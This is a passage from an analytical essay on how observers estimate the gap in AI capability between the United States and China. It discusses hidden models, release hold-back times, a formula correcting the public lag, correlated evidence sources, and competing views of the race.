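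In the third case, the evidence was public all along. While designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of messages with chosen differences. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it and asked IBM to keep it quiet. IBM strengthened the cipher against the attack, and the government made DES a public standard in 1977. Outsiders could examine the cipher's substitution tables, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them, and many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

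Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, and found that the US encryption standard DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers of DES had known about the technique. An open-weight model could likewise have been built with a method its developer hasn't explained. Outsiders could measure the unusual performance but might attribute it to more chips, leaked test questions or distillation. DeepSeek-V3 was easier to interpret because DeepSeek described most of its methods.

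Neither cryptographic secret required equipment on the scale that a large AI model does. The atomic bomb did, and the United States hid its enormous plants from the public and from Germany but not from Soviet spies. AI combines both kinds of secret. A team can hide a better algorithm as easily as GCHQ hid its mathematics, but it needs a great many chips to build a frontier model with it.

### When a state would choose to reveal

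Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, winter 2019–20) examines why a government would reveal a military capability that loses value when an opponent learns of it. A capability cannot deter an opponent who does not know it exists. Revealing it can bring political benefits, but also gives the opponent a chance to develop countermeasures.

Green and Long argue that whether a state reveals or conceals a military capability depends mainly on two things. A state is more willing to reveal a capability when it has other ways to achieve the same result, because it loses less if the opponent counters the one it revealed. It is also more willing when it expects the opponent to be unable or unwilling to respond effectively. It will usually conceal a capability that is both hard to replace and easy to counter. Their evidence comes from the Cold War,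 when the United States had several secret ways to threaten Soviet nuclear forces.

For AI, the argument applies differently to a particular attack and to the system that found it. A software company can fix a flaw once it learns of it, so a government that plans to exploit it has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret. The ability to find new flaws is harder to counter. When OpenAI told the maintainers of Chrome's V8 engine about the two flaws Astra had used, they could fix those flaws, but OpenAI still had a model that could look for others. A government could similarly reveal that it has a powerful hacking model without disclosing any targets.

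Revealing even a model's general ability can prompt a rival to respond. The announcement of Mythos may have helped to intimidate China, but it also gave China a reason to invest in defences and competing models. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for China to develop its own Mythos.

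If Beijing revealed a system far ahead of its public models, Washington could also tighten chip controls further. By Green and Long's reasoning, that would give Beijing more reason to hide the system, especially if China had only one and needed foreign chips to improve it. A less advanced model would be safer to reveal and might bring prestige and customers.

The argument fits AI imperfectly because companies rather than governments have made most of the disclosures so far. Anthropic and OpenAI also had customers, investors and safety concerns to consider, and there is no public evidence that either government has weighed whether to reveal a secret AI system of its own. Green and Long's theory can help explain why a state might hide such a system, but a lack of disclosure is not evidence that one exists.

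## Combining the evidence into an estimate of a rival

An analyst usually has evidence about a rival from several channels at once, and the channels err in different ways.

| Channel | Can it overstate the rival? | Can it understate the rival? | When it arrives | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Hardly, though memorised answers can raise scores | Easily, if the developer keeps a better model or testers elicit poorly | After the hold-back time, sometimes weeks after a hosted version | Anyone with enough chips |
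| Hosted model | Somewhat, if a stronger model answers the test questions | Easily, through refusals and low effort settings | On launch day | Any customer, while the developer watches |
| Reported score | Easily, through leaked tasks or selected results | Easily, through a small budget or a poor harness | At launch or earlier | Anyone who has both the model and the test |
| Technical report | Somewhat, by leaving out costs and failed experiments | Easily, by leaving out methods | With the release or months later | Anyone with the weights can check the model's size, but hardly anyone can check the training |
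| Announcement of an unreleased system | Easily, unless others can verify the result | Easily, since the developer can stay silent | Weeks or months before release | Invited testers, or any specialist if the result is a proof |
| Observed use | Somewhat, if skilled people or a foreign model did the work | Easily, since operators can use weaker public models | Weeks or months after the operation, if ever | The model's provider and the victims, or others if investigators publish the files |

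Every kind of public evidence can understate a rival's capability, so the kinds differ mainly in how easily they can overstate it. Open weights are hard to use to overstate capability, because a developer can only improve their scores on tasks it has never seen by training a better model. But a developer can easily understate its capability by withholding weights. A reported score can be too high or too low, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum until an outsider reproduces it.

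When a company reports a higher score than a careful outside test produces, the test is the better guide to the released model. The higher score may still reflect something the company has in its laboratory, as OpenAI's first scores for o3 did.

### Correcting the public lag

The lag between two countries' releases differs from the true gap, the number of months between when each country first had a system at a given level, released or not. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* acknowledges that its figure is probably too small whenever closed laboratories have better models they have not released.

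Suppose the observer's own country first reaches some level of capability in month a, and the rival reaches it in month b. Each then waits for its hold-back time, so outsiders get the two models in months a + h_own and b + h_rival. The public lag is the difference between these release dates:

public lag = (b + h_rival) − (a + h_own)

The true gap is b − a. Rearranging gives

true gap = public lag + own hold-back time − rival's hold-back time

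An American observer might start from the public lag of eight months that CAISI gave for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and assume that American companies hold models back for three months before release and Chinese companies for two. The true gap would then be 8 + 3 − 2 = 9 months. For example, an American company has a capability in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company releases an equally good model eight months later, in December, but has had it since October, nine months after the American company.

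If the two countries were level, the Chinese company would also have had the capability in January and then held the model back for 11 months, which is the public lag plus the American hold-back. A wait that long is possible. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. But 11 months would be very long for a Chinese company that competes by releasing models quickly.

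A Chinese observer can use the same formula with the roles reversed. The public lag becomes −8, and −8 + 2 − 3 gives −9, the same gap with the opposite sign. Each government can ask its own companies how long they hold models back, but has to guess the rival's figure. Guessing is harder for the American government, because Chinese developers seldom announce a model before outsiders can use it.

The next table varies the example. All figures are in months.

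| Situation | Public lag | American hold-back | Chinese hold-back | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| American companies wait three months longer | 5 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Chinese companies wait two months longer | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Chinese progress slips by two months | 10 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Chinese companies had the capability as early as American ones | 8 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

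When American companies wait longer to release models, the public lag shrinks even if China has not caught up. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026) thinks such delays explain most of the apparent narrowing in July 2026. Kimi K3 seemed almost level with the best public American models, but OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger ones because they were unsure of the legal position.

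A lag that grows from eight to ten months is just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware repeats a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The true gap is widening if Z.ai lacks the chips to train its next model, but only the release is late if the model is finished and Z.ai lacks the chips to serve it to customers.

The hold-back times are the least certain numbers in the sum. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) counts 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It counts 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February and that the release of Fable 5 in June ended the wait. Redwood Research thinks companies now release models soon after testing them because competition forces them to. That could change once models do much of the work of AI research. In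 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. If each term in the example could be wrong by two months, the true gap could be from three to 15 months.

### Where the formula breaks down

China will reach today's American level in nine months, the length of its current lag, only if both countries improve at the same pace. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, Anthropic gains almost 19 points in nine months, and Moonshot would need about 16 months to gain as many. Anthropic's rate includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Without that model, the rate is 18.1 points a year and Moonshot would need about 12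 months.

The lag also has to be steady, and it probably isn't. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it moves in cycles, in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent model. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle. *How far behind are open models* finds instead that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both can be right, since Cloutier and colleagues measure how long others take to match a fixed model, while the other paper compares them with a frontier that keeps moving.

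The date of a measurement matters a good deal. Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models in between, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Another assumption is that whatever China hides today is an early version of something it will release later. A separate secret programme breaks this assumption, because its system has no release date and so no hold-back time. The formula would still give nine months, but that would be the gap with Chinese companies, not the Chinese state. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses three ways Beijing might treat a model as dangerous as Mythos. It could let companies publish as before, which would keep hold-back times short. It could copy Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations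 access to Mythos Preview, and ordinary outsiders would wait much longer. Or it could nationalise the work, and the strongest model would not be released publicly.

The formula fails in a different way when a company makes a sudden algorithmic advance. Suppose American companies lead by nine months, and a Chinese company finds a training method worth 12 months of ordinary progress. The Chinese company is then three months ahead, but outsiders will still calculate a nine-month American lead until the company releases something. Something close to this happened with OpenAI's o1. In the summer of 2024, open models were closing in on the best closed models of the older kind, but by Redwood Research's account, OpenAI had already had a new kind of model for more than half a year without releasing it.

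Even a correct estimate of the gap measures only the time between the dates when each side has a comparable system. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of restricting open models, separates this gap from the time people need to switch to a substitute and from the damage or protection that results from using it. A state whose models are nine months behind could be further behind in hacking, or not behind at all, depending on its hackers.

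### What independent evidence adds

Several sources reduce the uncertainty only if they can be wrong separately. Suppose one source puts the public lag at eight months with a typical error of three months. If n sources of that quality have errors with a correlation of r, their average has a typical error of

3 × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Combining three sources with uncorrelated errors (r = 0) reduces the error to 1.7 months. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.8, combining three sources still leaves an error of 2.8 months, hardly better than using one source.

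A developer's own scores, its technical report, a ranking for which it chose the model version, and news stories about them have highly correlated errors because they all depend on one company's choices. Outside analysts can inherit these errors. The blogger scaling01 first estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index by converting its score on Artificial Analysis's index, which gave 158.3. A second estimate, based on Epoch AI's early tests and Moonshot's published results, was 155.5. The second estimate is better, but it still depends partly on Moonshot's own reporting. So does the lag of about five months that scaling01 derived from it.

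The two countries' progress is not independent either. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. If Chinese models depend heavily on copying, a longer American hold-back both hides the American lead and leaves Chinese developers with older models to copy, which may slow them down months later. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats a hold-back as a simple delay.

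Chip counts, files that attackers leave behind, and tests of the weights on unpublished tasks are much closer to independent. People inside the industry are another source. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, while Tencent's Yao Shunyu thought China could catch up in three to five years. Chinese executives who want more chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are, which makes their pessimism somewhat weaker evidence.

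Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's AI division from 2025 to 2026 and now teaches at Peking University, has less reason to please anyone. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he says the gap is widening and that Anthropic's Claude Code is common in the industry. If ByteDance had a much better coding model of its own, its researchers would have little need for an American one. According to Index.vn's summary of the interview, he also thinks Chinese models' strong test scores do not always carry over to real work. But he knows one company well, and only up to when he left.

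Official records can also reveal what a developer has not mentioned. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* describes a 78-page report on a Chinese government website about research funding. Four of Z.ai's founders had worked on a project, begun in 2018, to analyse social media and map people's connections. Part of the money came from an institute that Britain's MI5 says has "very strong ties" to China's main spy agency. The report is evidence of a connection between the founders and the state's interests, but contains almost nothing about what Z.ai's models can do now.

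Evidence about systems that a state uses only internally would have to come mostly from spies, whistleblowers, leaks or hacking. Scher and Thiergart list these methods and rate hacking as moderately feasible within one to three years. These sources add the most to an estimate because they can reveal a separate secret programme that benchmark results would not show.

### Two readings of the same gap

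People who agree on the public lag still disagree about how worried to be. Qian argues that American fear of China is greater than the measured gap justifies. She starts from Dario Amodei's claim that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better".

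Qian traces this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of six beliefs about China's advantages in talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of its open-weight models and how widely people use AI. She thinks most of them are wrong or irrelevant to frontier models. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so both countries' laboratories train on much the same internet. She argues that people make these mistakes partly because they read Chinese policy documents as descriptions of what China has already achieved.

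Judging a rival by its resources has led to error before. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast from the capacity of Soviet factories that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was wrong, as Minval Politika notes in its summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. Some people also gain from fear of a rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the race with China to argue against regulation and for military contracts. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that in Washington one can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. She also told The Korea Times that the gap between the two countries' models is "narrow and fragile", so one can doubt the race story without believing that the United States has a large lead.

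The opposite worry is that benchmarks miss hidden strength. Alex Stamos, for example, suspects that China has excellent private models. Arnold adds in AI Frontiers that a state afraid of sabotage might spread false information to make its progress look smaller. Qian does not fully answer this worry, because she measures the gap with Epoch AI's index, which covers only models that outsiders can test. Under the formula's assumptions, though, China could have secretly reached parity only if its leading companies were holding models back for about 11 months, or if a separate programme had a great many chips.

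Qian's reading would be hard to defend if a Chinese model led on tests with unpublished tasks, or if Chinese-made chips became good and plentiful enough to use the extra electricity for computing. A steady flow of researchers from American to Chinese laboratories would also count against it.

Evidence against hidden strength is harder to identify, because a believer can explain any weak release as a decoy. Training dates offer a partial check. A model trained on text from two months before its release cannot have been finished 11 months earlier, though the company could still have an older private model that is just as good. It would be stronger evidence if investigators found elite Chinese units relying on foreign models, or could account for nearly all of China's chips. Any of these findings should lower an estimate of hidden strength.

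Others think the frontier is the wrong thing to measure. Graham Webster of Stanford, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, points out that each country's models can do things for a user that the other's cannot. Users can run the best Chinese models on their own machines without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with any leading American model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on kinds of progress other than frontier capability. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Adoption figures could test this view, but the plan doesn't make clear what counts as adoption, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether China has met its targets.
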